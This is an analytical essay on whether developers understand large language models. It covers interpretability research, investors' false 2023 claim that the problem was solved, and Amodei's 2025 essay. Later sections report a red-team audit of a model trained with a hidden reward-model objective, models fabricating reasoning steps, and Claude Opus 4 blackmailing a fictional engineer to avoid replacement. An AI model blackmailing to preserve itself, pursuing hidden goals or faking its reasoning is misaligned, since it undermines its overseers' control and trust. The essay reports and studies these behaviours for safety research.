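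Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made a fuller version of Pichai's argument at a conference in Geneva on 30 May 2024. Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Sam Altman (remote) and Nick Thompson (in-person)* (2024) contains a machine-made transcript. The interviewer, Nicholas Thompson of The Atlantic, reminded Altman that he had said in an earlier conversation that he would worry much less about AI if people could understand what happened inside it. Altman conceded that OpenAI had "certainly" not solved interpretability. Thompson asked whether that was a reason to stop releasing more powerful models. "We don't understand what's happening in your brain at a neuron-by-neuron level," Altman replied, adding that people can still follow rules and explain why they think something. He said the behaviour of OpenAI's systems was "extremely well characterized".

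This is partly right. Patients trust surgeons because of their training, examinations and record, though nobody has mapped their neurons, and a tested record is evidence about a machine too. Understanding each neuron may not be a sensible aim. Altman had told Harvard Magazine (2024) that month that he was unsure it was "the right quest", and interpretability researchers mostly look for features and circuits instead. But Thompson had asked about understanding what happens in the model, which requires less than explaining every neuron.

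The comparison is weaker on rules and explanations. A surgeon knows that ignoring the rules can lead to losing a licence, paying damages or going to prison. A model faces no such penalties, so responsibility for its errors has to rest with the people who built and released it. Pelley was questioning one of those people, and an answer about the human mind leaves out his responsibility. Models' explanations of themselves can also be false. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. Their trace showed parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the sum and another working out the last digit. People misreport their reasons too, but in the model's case researchers could compare the explanation with the computation.

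Anyone who holds a network's weights can read and change every number in it, which no neuroscientist can do with a living brain. Altman made a similar point in a conversation with Bill Gates published in January 2024. Slashdot's *Bill Gates Interviews Sam Altman, Who Predicts Fastest Tech Revolution 'By Far'* reports that he expected it to be easier to understand how an AI encodes a creative work than how a brain does. Gates was "pretty sure" that people would understand it within five years. If both were right, not understanding the brain is a poor excuse for not understanding a model. Altman also told an audience in Geneva that it is a mistake to assume such systems think like humans and that he tries to regard them as an "alien intelligence", which makes a person's track record a doubtful guide to how a model will behave.

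Salvaggio (2025), in *The Black Box Myth*, accepts Altman's point that one can know a system by the rules it follows, but objects that people outside the industry do not know those rules. Companies decide whether to disclose their models' instructions and training data, so he calls this gap a policy decision, not a black box. Bengali is a mild example of the distinction. Google had published the language's share of PaLM's training data, so Mitchell could correct a national broadcast using a table in a paper.

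## 2023 to 2024: investors tell governments the problem is solved

In April 2023 Pichai said on television that people in his field could not quite tell why a model gave a particular answer. In November a group of investors and programmers told President Biden that this was no longer a problem.

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that directed the government to develop guidelines for testing AI models. Many in Silicon Valley objected. According to Press Herald, investors and open-source advocates thought that Google, Microsoft and OpenAI welcomed regulation because it would protect their lead. Four days after the signing, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a Californian venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, published a letter to Biden. In it, the firm acknowledged that advocates of safety rules often call AI models black boxes, but claimed that "recent advancements"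 had "resolved this issue" and that open-source models could therefore be trusted.

### One sentence in three documents

The fullest account is *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They campaign for a halt to the development of superhuman AI, so their account needs checking against other evidence. They list Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta, the programmer John Carmack and the economist Tyler Cowen among the letter's signatories. Colin McNamara, an engineer who said he had signed the letter, summarised it on his blog the day it appeared. According to his post, *Open Source AI* (McNamara, 2023), the letter objected to the order's broad definitions and praised open models because outsiders can find their biases and vulnerabilities. He did not mention the sentence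 about the black box.

Martin Casado, a general partner at a16z, submitted a statement on 6 December to a Senate forum on AI risk and "doomsday scenarios". In *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (2023), he wrote that "recent advances by the AI industry have now solved this problem", but he did not name a researcher, a paper or a method. The forum was one of nine that Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, and three other senators held that autumn. Senator Todd Young, one of the hosts, later told Casado in a conversation published by a16z that the forums were roundtables without cameras, so the public depends largely on written statements to know what the senators heard.

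They also heard the opposite from Mike Capps, who took part in the series for Howso, a company whose systems can show which data led to an answer. WRAL TechWire's *AI safety is imperative* (2023), an article about his appearance, describes mainstream AI as essentially a "black box" for the user and Howso's method as an alternative. Both men described the technology in ways that suited their businesses.

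The third document, Andreessen Horowitz's *Written Evidence on Large Language Models*, went to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee for its inquiry into large language models. It is largely the Senate statement, hastily adapted for British readers. Casado had told the senators that America's AI leadership was crucial because of "our dynamic with China". The British version changed "our" to "the West's" but still called America's leadership crucial, before turning to Britain's place as "a technological beacon". Yudkowsky and Soares report that this evidence repeated the "resolved" sentence. The blogger Scott Alexander had already objected to the claim in February 2024, in a passage reproduced in Scene Wiki's *A16Z*. He wrote that no AI researcher would support it, and that the firm either misunderstood the basics of a field it invested in or was committing perjury. Perjury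 is probably the wrong word, since people who send written evidence to a parliamentary committee rarely do so on oath.

Reusing text may explain how a single false sentence reached three audiences, but it does not fully excuse the firm. The Senate version is worded differently from the letter, so somebody rewrote the sentence and kept the claim.

### What the claim was for

Casado put the sentence in a section against prohibiting open-source AI, where he argues by analogy with ordinary software. When programmers publish their code, thousands or even millions of people can read each line, find flaws and fix them, and this scrutiny "makes overbearing regulations unnecessary". The black-box objection threatens the analogy because a company that releases an open-weight model publishes mainly a file of numbers, and nobody finds flaws by reading them.

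The largest version of Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023, had 70 billion weights. If a million volunteers each read one weight per second, they would finish in under twenty hours, but none of them would have a reason to mark a weight as wrong. Casado's case against regulation relied on a kind of inspection that publishing a model would not bring unless the black-box problem was solved.

Casado could have truthfully made a weaker argument for open models. Clément Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, told the US House of Representatives that open science and open source "prevent black-box systems", as quoted in VentureBeat's *Hugging Face CEO tells US House open source AI is extremely aligned*. That is correct if the complaint is secrecy, because outsiders who have the weights can run their own tests and interpretability experiments. Casado made a similar point when he wrote that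 academics need open models because they can't afford to build their own. But publishing a model does not remove the opacity that comes from its complexity, which is the kind Casado claimed the industry had overcome.

Even if the claim had been true, it would not have settled whether open-weight models need special rules, because officials were worried mainly about misuse. NTIA, the US agency responsible for telecommunications policy, listed the concerns in *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models Widely Available*, a consultation that followed from Biden's order. Nobody monitors what people do with a downloaded model, and people could use one to make sexual images of others without their consent or to run disinformation campaigns. People could misuse a perfectly understood model in the same ways, and its makers could not recall it.

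The black-box problem is also not an argument against open models in particular. Closed models are just as complex, and outsiders cannot examine their weights at all. So the sentence was false and nearly irrelevant to the decision governments faced. In July 2024 the same agency advised against restricting open weights for the time being and recommended that the government monitor the risks. That advice was close to what the investors wanted, and it did not depend on anyone having solved interpretability.

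### What researchers could do at the time

The letter did not identify the "recent advancements". The most likely candidate is a result that Anthropic announced in October 2023, a month earlier. Its researchers had used a sparse autoencoder to split 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, many of which matched recognisable concepts. The network was a toy language model with a single layer, whereas commercial models have dozens of layers and far more neurons in each. Anthropic said the main obstacle to interpreting large models was now engineering rather than science. This meant that the work on large models was still to be done, though a hurried reader could take it to mean that the problem was solved.

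A list of features also falls well short of what Casado claimed. He wrote that safety advocates complain that "the reasoning behind" AI models' conclusions cannot be explained, which is the subject of the fourth of the five questions. Features are only the parts of such an explanation. Lindsey and colleagues assembled them into one for the Dallas prompt more than a year after Casado's statement.

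Interpretability research made real progress in 2024. Dean Ball, a policy writer, wrote that year in Hyperdimensional's *On AI "Black Boxes"* that researchers had found tens of millions of features in models such as Claude and GPT-4 within a few months, and that sparse autoencoders had worked better than he would have guessed two years before. He still thought the field was "just scratching the surface". He cited Chris Olah, a leading interpretability researcher at Anthropic, who had written that most features might be too rare for current methods ever to resolve. Olah compared them to dark matter. Leo Gao, who worked on sparse autoencoders at OpenAI, said in 2024 that it was "quite accurate to say we don't understand how neural networks work".

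A December 2024 demonstration by Transluce, an independent research laboratory, illustrates what counted as a success a year after Casado's statement. Chatbots of the time often answered that 9.11 was larger than 9.9. Transluce had recorded which texts most strongly activated each internal unit of a small open model, Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, and had trained another model to summarise the results in English. When the researchers asked Llama which number was bigger, it gave the usual wrong answer. Some of the units most active at the word "bigger" had summaries about the September 11 attacks, dates or Bible verses. In a calendar or a Bible, 9.11 does come after 9.9. The researchers suppressed the units for dates and Bible verses, and the model answered correctly.

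Yudkowsky, who was in the audience, applauded. He writes that he had never before seen anyone debug a language model's thought directly, and that the same repair would have been trivial in a five-line Python program. That comparison bears on the investors' analogy between weights and source code. The demonstration also depended on open weights, so it supports Casado's case for open models but contradicts his claim about them.

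### Admissions without a correction

Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, wrote that "almost any researcher in machine learning should have known that this statement was false" and that it was not "within the bounds of reasonable misinterpretation". Nanda works for a company that Andreessen Horowitz accused of wanting regulation for its own benefit, but his judgement agrees with the published research of the time.

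Two of the people responsible came to agree with him. Carmack said he "hadn't proofread" the letter and called the statement "clearly incorrect, but I don't care much about that issue". Casado conceded under questioning that it was not true. The journalist Garrison Lovely drew attention to both admissions on X in June 2024, so the book's website is not the only source for them. Carmack seems to have signed because he cared about open source and regarded the rest as detail. But White House staff had no way of knowing which sentences the signatories had read. They would reasonably have taken the names of a famous programmer and one of the founders of modern AI as a guarantee of the technical claims, which they were least able to check.

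Yudkowsky and Soares write that, as far as they know, neither the firm nor any signatory contacted either government to correct the record. They cannot rule out a private message, but the public record supports them, at least in the American case. A copy of Casado's statement archived from Schumer's Senate website in June 2025, a year after the admissions, still included the sentence, with no correction. Anyone who followed the links to participants' statements in the Senate's AI roadmap would have found the claim there.

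The firm could easily have delivered a correction. In July 2024 its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, complained in a podcast that they had failed to get a meeting with Biden. *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (Masnick, 2026) quotes them as saying they had met his chief of staff, his national security adviser and his commerce secretary, and had spent "a tremendous amount of time" with members of Congress. The firm also remained influential. *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation* (Brice, 2024) describes its campaign that year against a California AI safety bill as a "winning crusade".

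### Whether the laboratories share the blame

In May 2024 Anthropic published a study that extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of its commercial models. Stephen Casper, an interpretability researcher at MIT, posted a critique that cited the investors' claim as an example of where exaggerated confidence in such research can lead. One commenter, who agreed with most of the critique, argued that this was unfair to Anthropic, because its team might overstate how useful its work was for safety but had never claimed to have solved interpretability. That same day the New York Times had quoted Olah as saying that many challenges lay ahead, though the one that had seemed scariest no longer looked like a roadblock. The paper included a section on the difficulty of evaluating the results, in which the researchers admitted that they might not be measuring what they really cared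 about.

Casper accepted most of this and agreed that Olah's team did a good job of noting what remained to be done. But he replied that when the public or a government comes to believe that researchers have solved interpretability, one has to ask why. He expected that phrases such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models" contributed to the belief. Few policymakers read as far as a paper's limitations section. He therefore thought it somewhat reasonable to ask researchers to write defensively, considering how a hostile or self-interested reader might use their words. He conceded that this could take considerable effort and might not be worth it.

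Another commenter thought the question let the investors off too lightly, and that Andreessen Horowitz had told "bald faced lies to major governments" rather than being misled by Anthropic's publicity.

The dates weaken Casper's example. Anthropic did not publish the phrase he complained about until six months after the letter to Biden, so it could not have misled the people who wrote the letter. The October 2023 announcement could have, and its remark about engineering is a better example of his point. Even so, more cautious wording may not have helped. Ball wrote for policymakers, was suspicious of regulation and was impressed by the new results, but he reported them accurately simply by reading what the researchers had written about their limits. Casado has a doctorate in computer science, but his statement cited no sources. Careful wording helps only readers who go to the source, and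 there is little sign that the people who wrote the letter did.

It is harder to establish that anyone lied, because a lie requires the speaker to know the claim is false. Carmack's admission is evidence that at least one signatory was careless. The firm's failure to correct the record is more serious, because Casado knew by June 2024 that the claim was false.

Casper's advice is still sound when the reader has better intentions, and its mildest form is easy to follow. A headline can include the number of layers in the model, or the share of its activity that the features explain, without losing much. Few specialists disagree about the state of the field. In September 2025 Casper, Nanda and several Anthropic researchers co-wrote a long review, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, with Sharkey, Chughtai and others.

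### How governments described the problem

The senators who had received Casado's statement did not adopt its claim. In May 2024 the forums' four hosts, known as the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, published a roadmap for AI policy. They noted that people have called some AI systems "black boxes", which raises the question of whether the companies using them comply with existing law. Where US law requires a clear understanding of how an automated system works, they wrote, the opacity of some systems "may be unacceptable". A plausible example is a lender that must tell a rejected applicant the reasons for its decision. The senators encouraged Senate committees to explore whether and when an explainability requirement might be necessary.

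The senators worded this carefully, attributing the term to others and not saying whether the obstacle was secrecy or complexity. The difference matters for their remedy, because no law can make a company explain what researchers cannot. Ball criticised the passage for this reason, arguing that nobody designs a network's abilities, that these emerge from training as prices emerge in a market, and that a complete explanation may never exist. He concluded that regulations expecting perfect explainability were "unlikely to age well". Casado had also opposed strict rules, but on the grounds that the box was open. Ball's premise fits the evidence better, though the senators could reply that a law may keep opaque systems out of certain decisions without requiring anyone to explain them.

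In Britain, the Lords committee reported in February 2024 after hearing 41 witnesses and receiving over 900 pages of written evidence, according to Lancaster University's *Large language models and generative AI*. The firm's claim was one sentence of that evidence. The peers opened their report by contrasting people who think AI is overhyped with others who worry that machines "will one day far outstrip our comprehension", which treats incomprehension as a fear about the future. They shared the investors' concern about regulatory capture, in which large companies bend the rules to their own advantage. SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024) quotes their warning that the risk was "real and growing". Horowitz had used the same term for parts of Biden's order in an interview reported in Axios' *AI startups and academics get louder in DC*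 (2024). That November the committee's chair, Tina Stowell, urged ministers to avoid policies that limit open-source AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Conservative peer urges government not to limit open source AI*, though nothing suggests that she relied on the black-box claim.

In its 2024 report *Governance of AI*, the House of Commons science committee went further than the Lords in the other direction. It called the black box perhaps the most far-reaching challenge that AI poses, and wrote that the reasoning behind some systems' recommendations "may be strictly unknowable". Even with "may", this goes too far. Lindsey and colleagues showed a year later that researchers can sometimes find the steps behind an answer and test them by intervening in the model. The committee had better support for its warning that a network may predict very well even though nobody can check its reasons,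 which is the difficulty Mount Sinai's doctors faced with Deep Patient.

The investors supported the Trump administration, which published *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025. The plan encourages open-source and open-weight models, and Casado, Midha and Torenberg (2025), in *The State of American AI Policy*, welcomed it for putting open source "at the center". But the plan also says that the inner workings of the most advanced systems are poorly understood, and that technologists often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output. It warns that this makes such systems hard to use in defence and wherever lives are at stake, and proposes a research programme on interpretability under DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Ball had worked on the plan as a White House adviser. The plan thus gave the investors the policy they had asked for in 2023, but contradicted the reason they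 had given for it, that the black box problem was solved.

The February 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, written by a large group of experts with the backing of some thirty governments, reached much the same judgement. It still described the inner workings of models as poorly understood and listed this among the technical obstacles to managing risk.

Open models were in dispute again by the summer of 2026, when Washington was considering curbs on Chinese open-source AI (Semafor, *Altman says he supports AI regulation*, 2026). That July, according to The State of AI, Andreessen Horowitz joined Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others in a new public letter defending open models, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not sign.

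## 2025: Dario Amodei's essay on the urgency of interpretability

In April 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive and a co-founder of Anthropic, published the essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* on his personal website. He wrote that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work", whereas investors had told governments in 2023 that the industry had solved the black-box problem. He also wrote that recent results made him feel "on the verge of cracking interpretability in a big way".

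A month earlier, his company Anthropic had paired the same claims in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), which announced its circuit research. The first paragraph includes the words "we don't understand how models do most of the things they do", and the post mentions an "AI microscope" soon afterwards. The claims are compatible, partly because they concern texts of very different lengths. Amodei's example of ignorance is that nobody knows, at a precise level, why a model summarising a financial document chooses one word over another. The circuits that encouraged him came from prompts of a few dozen words at most.

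### One argument from two claims

Amodei begins with the problems that arise because developers don't understand how their models work. They cannot rule out that training will produce a model that deceives people, and he thinks questioning the model is about as reliable as asking a suspected terrorist whether he is one. They find jailbreaks, the prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards, only by trial and error. Lenders cannot use a model for mortgage decisions that the law requires them to explain.

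Amodei combines the claim that AI is opaque with the claim that interpretability is making progress to argue for hurrying the research. Without the second claim, the first could be a case for stopping. He would "bet strongly" on having an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, meaning a scan with a high probability of finding tendencies to lie or seek power, weaknesses to jailbreaks and much else. But he also thinks that AI equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. He therefore describes a race between interpretability and model intelligence, and asks readers to help interpretability win. His argument needs both claims, because nobody would need to hurry if the industry had solved the problem, as Casado wrote, and nobody would have a reason to invest if the problem were hopeless.

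Five to ten years from April 2025 is 2030 to 2035, so on his own estimates the scan could arrive at least two years after the systems it is meant to examine. He hopes that export controls would give the United States a lead of one or two years over China, and that it could use part of that lead for interpretability. Even if the powerful systems came as late as the end of 2027 and the United States used two full years, that time would run out at the end of 2029, before the earliest date for the scan.

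Anthropic's goal that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027 would close the gap if met, but it is much more ambitious than Amodei's own bet. In October 2026, Dean Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional that the field was still "very far from being solved".

### How many features Anthropic had found

Amodei writes that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. By those figures the company had found about 3 per cent, which he calls a small fraction, but 30 million is too high.

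Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three sparse autoencoders on the model. Researchers choose in advance how many features an autoencoder may have, and training sometimes leaves some of them unused. The team called a feature dead if it was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Features in the autoencoder | Share dead | Features left |
|---|---|---|
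| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 11.7 million |

Some of the dead features may represent concepts too rare to appear in the sample, but the team treated them mainly as a fault that better training might reduce. Excluding dead features, the largest autoencoder had about 12 million, a little over 1 per cent of a billion.

The billion is also a guess. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, gives a much lower estimate, based on theoretical work suggesting that the number of things a network can store grows with the square of the length of its internal vectors. If Claude 3 Sonnet's vectors have about 8,200 entries, it could store about 67 million things, and Anthropic would have found about 17 per cent of them. Anthropic has not published the model's size, so outsiders cannot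 say which estimate is closer.

One of the team's own tests showed that the list of features was incomplete, even without a known total. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60 per cent of them. Common concepts nearly always had a feature, but rare ones often did not. The team estimated that finding a feature for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would take an autoencoder with about a billion working features. The features also came from a single layer in the middle of the model, and they left up to 35 per cent of the variation in that layer's activity unexplained.

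Changing the features Anthropic found also changes the model's behavior. One feature became active at "rihgt", a misspelled variable name in a short Python program, and at similar bugs in two other programming languages, but not at spelling mistakes in ordinary English. When the researchers set it to a high value on correct code, the model invented an error message. When they set it far below zero on the faulty code, the model gave the result the program would have produced without the bug. This is good evidence for Amodei's statement that researchers can find a concept inside a commercial model and turn it up or down.

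It is weaker evidence about safety. The team also found features related to deception and power-seeking but warned against reading much into them, because knowing about lies, being able to lie, and actually lying are different things.

### Circuits by the hour

Amodei bases his optimism more on circuits than on features. "One year ago we couldn't trace the thoughts of a neural network," he writes; "today we can." He retells the Dallas example and mentions that the model plans ahead when it writes poems. He adds that Anthropic has found only a small number of circuits "through a manual process" and that he expects there to be millions.

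Amodei leaves out two figures that Anthropic had published the month before. Lindsey and colleagues reported a success rate of about one prompt in four, and Anthropic estimated that each circuit took a few hours of labour, even for prompts of only tens of words. At two hours each, a million circuits would take one person about a thousand years of full-time work. A policymaker who read only the essay would learn that the work was slow and unfinished, but not that it failed on most prompts.

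The researchers expected Claude 3.5 Haiku to improvise its poems, choosing a rhyme only when it reached the end of a line. They gave it a first line that ended in "grab it", and it completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". The trace showed features for "rabbit" and "habit" already active before the second line began. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". It is a good sign that the method produced a result they did not expect. But they found planned words in only about half the poems they examined, and could not tell whether the model had not planned the others or their tool had missed the features.

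How much the tool misses depends on the replacement model, whose errors the researchers correct for each prompt. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, reports that without these corrections, the replacement for a small 18-layer model had a most likely next token that matched the original's on only about half of the prompts.

Other groups have since been able to check and extend the work. In May 2025 Anthropic released the software for open-weight models. *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), the post announcing the release, describes the graphs as "(partially)" revealing a model's steps. According to *ADAG* (2026), Arora and colleagues found very similar steps from city to state to capital in the open model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, so the Dallas result is not unique to Claude. *ADAG* itself presents a pipeline that automatically groups and describes the features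 in a graph, and uses questions about state capitals as a test case. That is a sensible choice because people had already worked out those steps by hand, but it doesn't show how the pipeline would do on a circuit nobody has understood.

### A planted flaw

Amodei acknowledges that knowing a model's features and circuits does not by itself make the model safer. As evidence that interpretability has practical use, he describes an experiment in which a "red team" deliberately gave a model a flaw and several "blue teams" tried to find it. He writes that multiple blue teams succeeded and that some of them used interpretability tools productively.

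Lindsey and colleagues describe the flaw. During training, developers often use a program called a reward model to score a language model's answers. The red team gave a version of Claude some documents about a fictional study, which found that reward models have odd preferences, such as chocolate in every recipe. The team trained the model to satisfy some of these preferences and penalised it for mentioning them. The model also began to satisfy others that the team had described but had not trained it on. When asked for a list of top law schools, for example, it sometimes added a reminder that anyone who witnesses a crime should call 9-1-1, the American emergency number.

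Lindsey's team then traced this model and found a feature for the reward models' preferences. It was active in all 100 short test conversations, whatever their subject, but in only one when the same text was not formatted as a conversation. Suppressing this feature and several related ones cut the share of answers that mentioned 9-1-1 from 42 to 6 per cent.

This test is the essay's best evidence that interpretability can help an auditor, although Amodei's summary does not show that any team needed the tools to succeed. The test was also easier than a real audit, because the model had read documents that spelled out the preferences. The tracing tool had learned its features from text that included them, so it had a feature for exactly this idea. A tendency that arose in training without any document describing it might not produce such a clear feature.

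When the researchers asked the model for the best soup ingredient, it answered "Chocolate", but that answer came mostly from pathways that did not involve the preference features. Even so, suppressing those features changed the answer to "vegetables".

### What Amodei asks for

Amodei addresses several audiences and gives each its own reason to act:

| Audience | Request | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rival companies such as Google DeepMind and OpenAI | Spend more on interpretability | Anthropic will otherwise try to turn it into a "unique advantage" |
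| Academic and independent researchers | Join the field | Much of the work needs little computing power |
| Neuroscientists | Consider switching | Data from artificial networks are easier to collect than data from brains |
| Job seekers | Apply to Anthropic's interpretability team | It has open positions |
| Governments | Make companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability before a release | Companies learn from one another, and the public can tell who is more responsible |
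| The United States and its allies | Control exports of advanced chips to China | A lead would give interpretability time |

Amodei does not want governments to require scans of AI models. The practice is so new, he writes, that it is unclear what a law should require companies to do. A tool that gives satisfying insight on one short prompt in four is indeed no basis for a legal standard. The disclosure rule he prefers would require little new work from Anthropic, which already publishes a Responsible Scaling Policy committing it to stricter safeguards as its models reach set levels of danger. He does not ask for public research money, which the Trump administration's AI plan proposed that July.

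The commercial advantage lies in industries that will pay for explanations of decisions, most obviously mortgage lending. Earlier that year, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei had a different emphasis. He said that interpretability had had "no commercial value" for the first four years, that such value was only now becoming a distant prospect, and that Anthropic had published all of this work because understanding models was "a public good". The two accounts do not conflict, since a company can publish its research and still sell products built on it, but by April he was forecasting success for a technology that he also planned to sell.

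The weakest part of Amodei's argument is the link between chips and interpretability. At the Council, he defended export controls because whoever leads in AI will have military and economic dominance. In the essay he adds that democracies could "spend" part of their lead on making interpretability work. That requires American companies to slow down, and in a footnote he is "quite skeptical" that even companies within democratic countries can do so. He compares it to stopping a freight train with a toe. He thinks a slowdown would be just barely possible if compelling evidence of danger emerged, and that interpretability is the most likely source of such evidence. Interpretability researchers therefore need the time a slowdown would give them, but the slowdown depends on evidence they have not yet produced. Immature tools might provide that evidence by catching one dangerous model early, but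 Amodei gives no reason to expect that they will.

### Whether the ignorance is unprecedented

Amodei says readers are right to be alarmed because this lack of understanding is "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". His first footnote, however, lists other systems that people understand in principle but not in detail, including economies, snowflakes, human evolution, the developing brain and cellular automata, which are simple computer rules that generate complicated patterns. Most of these are natural, and economies are not products that companies sell, so the claim can still hold if "technology" means things that engineers build for customers.

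Ball's comparison is harder to dismiss. He calls our ignorance of language models "not an unprecedented state of affairs", because people ran steam engines long before science could explain them. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of mines by 1712, and Sadi Carnot published the theory that led to thermodynamics in 1824.

Newcomen, however, knew what the piston, the boiler and each valve were for, because he had put them there. He lacked a general theory of how much work a given amount of heat can do. The makers of a language model, by contrast, know the principles but not what the parts do.

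Aspirin is a closer comparison. Bayer began selling it in 1899, but John Vane did not explain how it relieves pain until 1971. Until then, doctors judged it by its effects on patients. Not knowing how a product works has therefore not always been a reason to keep it off the market, provided that people can test what it does. At the Council, Amodei made a similar point about people when he said that no quality-assurance engineer could guarantee that a person will never behave badly.

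Testing works for aspirin because a tablet has the same effect in a trial as it does at home. Amodei worried that a deceptive model might behave well only during tests. Volkswagen's diesel cars did this with emissions tests, but engineers had written the software that detected them. A product that learned to do this in training, without anyone intending it, would have no obvious precedent. Amodei wrote that there was no solid evidence of such deception outside somewhat artificial experiments. The word "unprecedented" therefore fits the danger he feared better than it fits the lack of understanding he was describing.

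### The objections of 2025

By the time the essay appeared, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already lost much of its confidence in sparse autoencoders, the method behind the 30 million features. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, discussed the field's waning enthusiasm in a March 2025 conversation recorded in *White-box Methods for AI Control*. His team had tested the features on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. Simple linear probes did better on kinds of request absent from their training data, and the team then put less effort into sparse autoencoders.

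The features may still be real despite this result. A probe learns from labelled examples of the concept its makers want to detect, so it has an advantage when they know what they are looking for. An autoencoder needs no labelled examples, so it may find a concept that nobody thought to test for, which is what an auditor would want. But people can name several items on Amodei's list for the scan in advance, such as lying and power-seeking, and for those the probe, which takes less compute, may be the better tool.

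Within weeks of the essay, Nanda (2025), writing in a personal capacity, made a broader argument in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He did not think current lines of research would produce highly reliable ways to check the safety of superintelligent systems, "with interpretability or otherwise". The methods make errors, and researchers have no independent record of a model's computation to check them against. Researchers also struggle to prove that something is absent. A harmless example is the poems in which Lindsey's team found no planned rhyme, since the model may still have planned one.

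Nanda wanted a portfolio of imperfect checks and asked colleagues to stop treating interpretability as "the one true path". He did not recommend relying on behavioural tests instead, since a sufficiently intelligent system could get round those too.

Amodei had not claimed that interpretability was the only path. He says in a footnote that other techniques matter as well, and his goal for 2027 is to detect "most" problems. The disagreement is about how reliable the tools can become. The auditor in the earlier example starts from a 10 per cent chance that a model has a dangerous tendency. If the method catches one such tendency in four, a clean result lowers that chance to 7.7 per cent. If it catches nine in ten, a clean result lowers the chance to 0.10 × 0.10 ÷ (0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90), or about 1.1 per cent. A tool could meet Anthropic's goal on average and still catch only one in four deceptive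 tendencies, if deception is the hardest problem to detect.

A portfolio of checks helps only if the checks fail on different models. Two checks that each miss half of the dangerous models will together miss a quarter if their failures are independent, but still half if both miss the same ones. In his eighth footnote, Amodei makes the related point that developers should treat interpretability like a hidden exam and be very hesitant to train a model on its results, because a model trained until the scan comes back clean may only have learned to pass the scan.

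Some of Nanda's readers were more sceptical than he was. In the replies to *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety researchers, one reader doubted that evidence from inside a model would convince other people that it was deceptive. If that reader is right, Amodei's hope of a "smoking gun" is in doubt, because governments and rival companies would have to believe the evidence before anyone slowed down. A picture of active features, which experts label by hand, may well persuade fewer people than a recording of a model doing harm.

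A reader of the LessWrong copy of *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* was more hopeful. The reader accepted that a system might game current methods, but thought those methods could help check whether a model's written reasoning matches its computation. Anthropic had already published a small example of such a check. When its researchers asked Claude for the cosine of a large number, Claude wrote that it had run a calculation, but they found no trace of one. When they also gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and made up steps that led to the hinted answer.

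Nanda went further later in the year, in an interview with Robert Wiblin for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Wiblin summed up Nanda's view by saying that the most ambitious vision of the field "is probably dead". Nanda called himself a convert to probes, "a really simple, really boring technique". He did not want people to give up on interpretability or cut investment in it sharply. He no longer thought it could guarantee that a model was not deceptive, but he didn't think anything else could either.

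In December he explained his team's new approach in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025). The team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole models and now chose tasks on which it could measure success in current systems. One of his examples came from Anthropic, whose researchers had studied whether Claude Sonnet could tell a test from real use. They had got further by adjusting the model's internal activity in one direction than by using more complex methods.

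## 2025: the Claude blackmail test and the claim that no one knows why

In May 2025, a month after Amodei's essay, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a 120-page system card, a report on its tests of the model. For the first time, the tests included a broad alignment assessment, which looked for deception, hidden goals and other unwanted tendencies. In one test, set in an invented company with invented emails, the model tried to blackmail a fictional engineer who was about to shut it down. The general press soon reported the result.

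### A test with two options

Testers at Anthropic told Claude to act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to emails. The emails implied that the company would soon take Claude offline and replace it with a new AI, and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an extramarital affair. The system prompt, the instructions a model receives before it starts work, told Claude to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Claude often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

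The figure most people quote, 84 per cent, comes from a version of the test in which the emails stated that the new system shared Claude's values and was more capable. The rate was higher when the emails implied that the new system did not share those values. Earlier models also chose blackmail in a noticeable share of runs, though less often.

The testers had found that Claude strongly preferred to argue for its survival by ethical means, such as emailing pleas to the people in charge, so they designed the scenario to let it only blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement. Anthropic described such extreme actions as rare and difficult to elicit in the finished model. This is compatible with the 84 per cent blackmail rate, because the behaviour was rare across all the situations the testers tried and the 84 per cent comes from the one they had built to produce it.

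Anthropic also noted that this first assessment did not use most of the mechanistic interpretability tools the company expected to matter in future audits. Nobody had traced the blackmail through the network as Lindsey and colleagues had traced the Dallas prompt.

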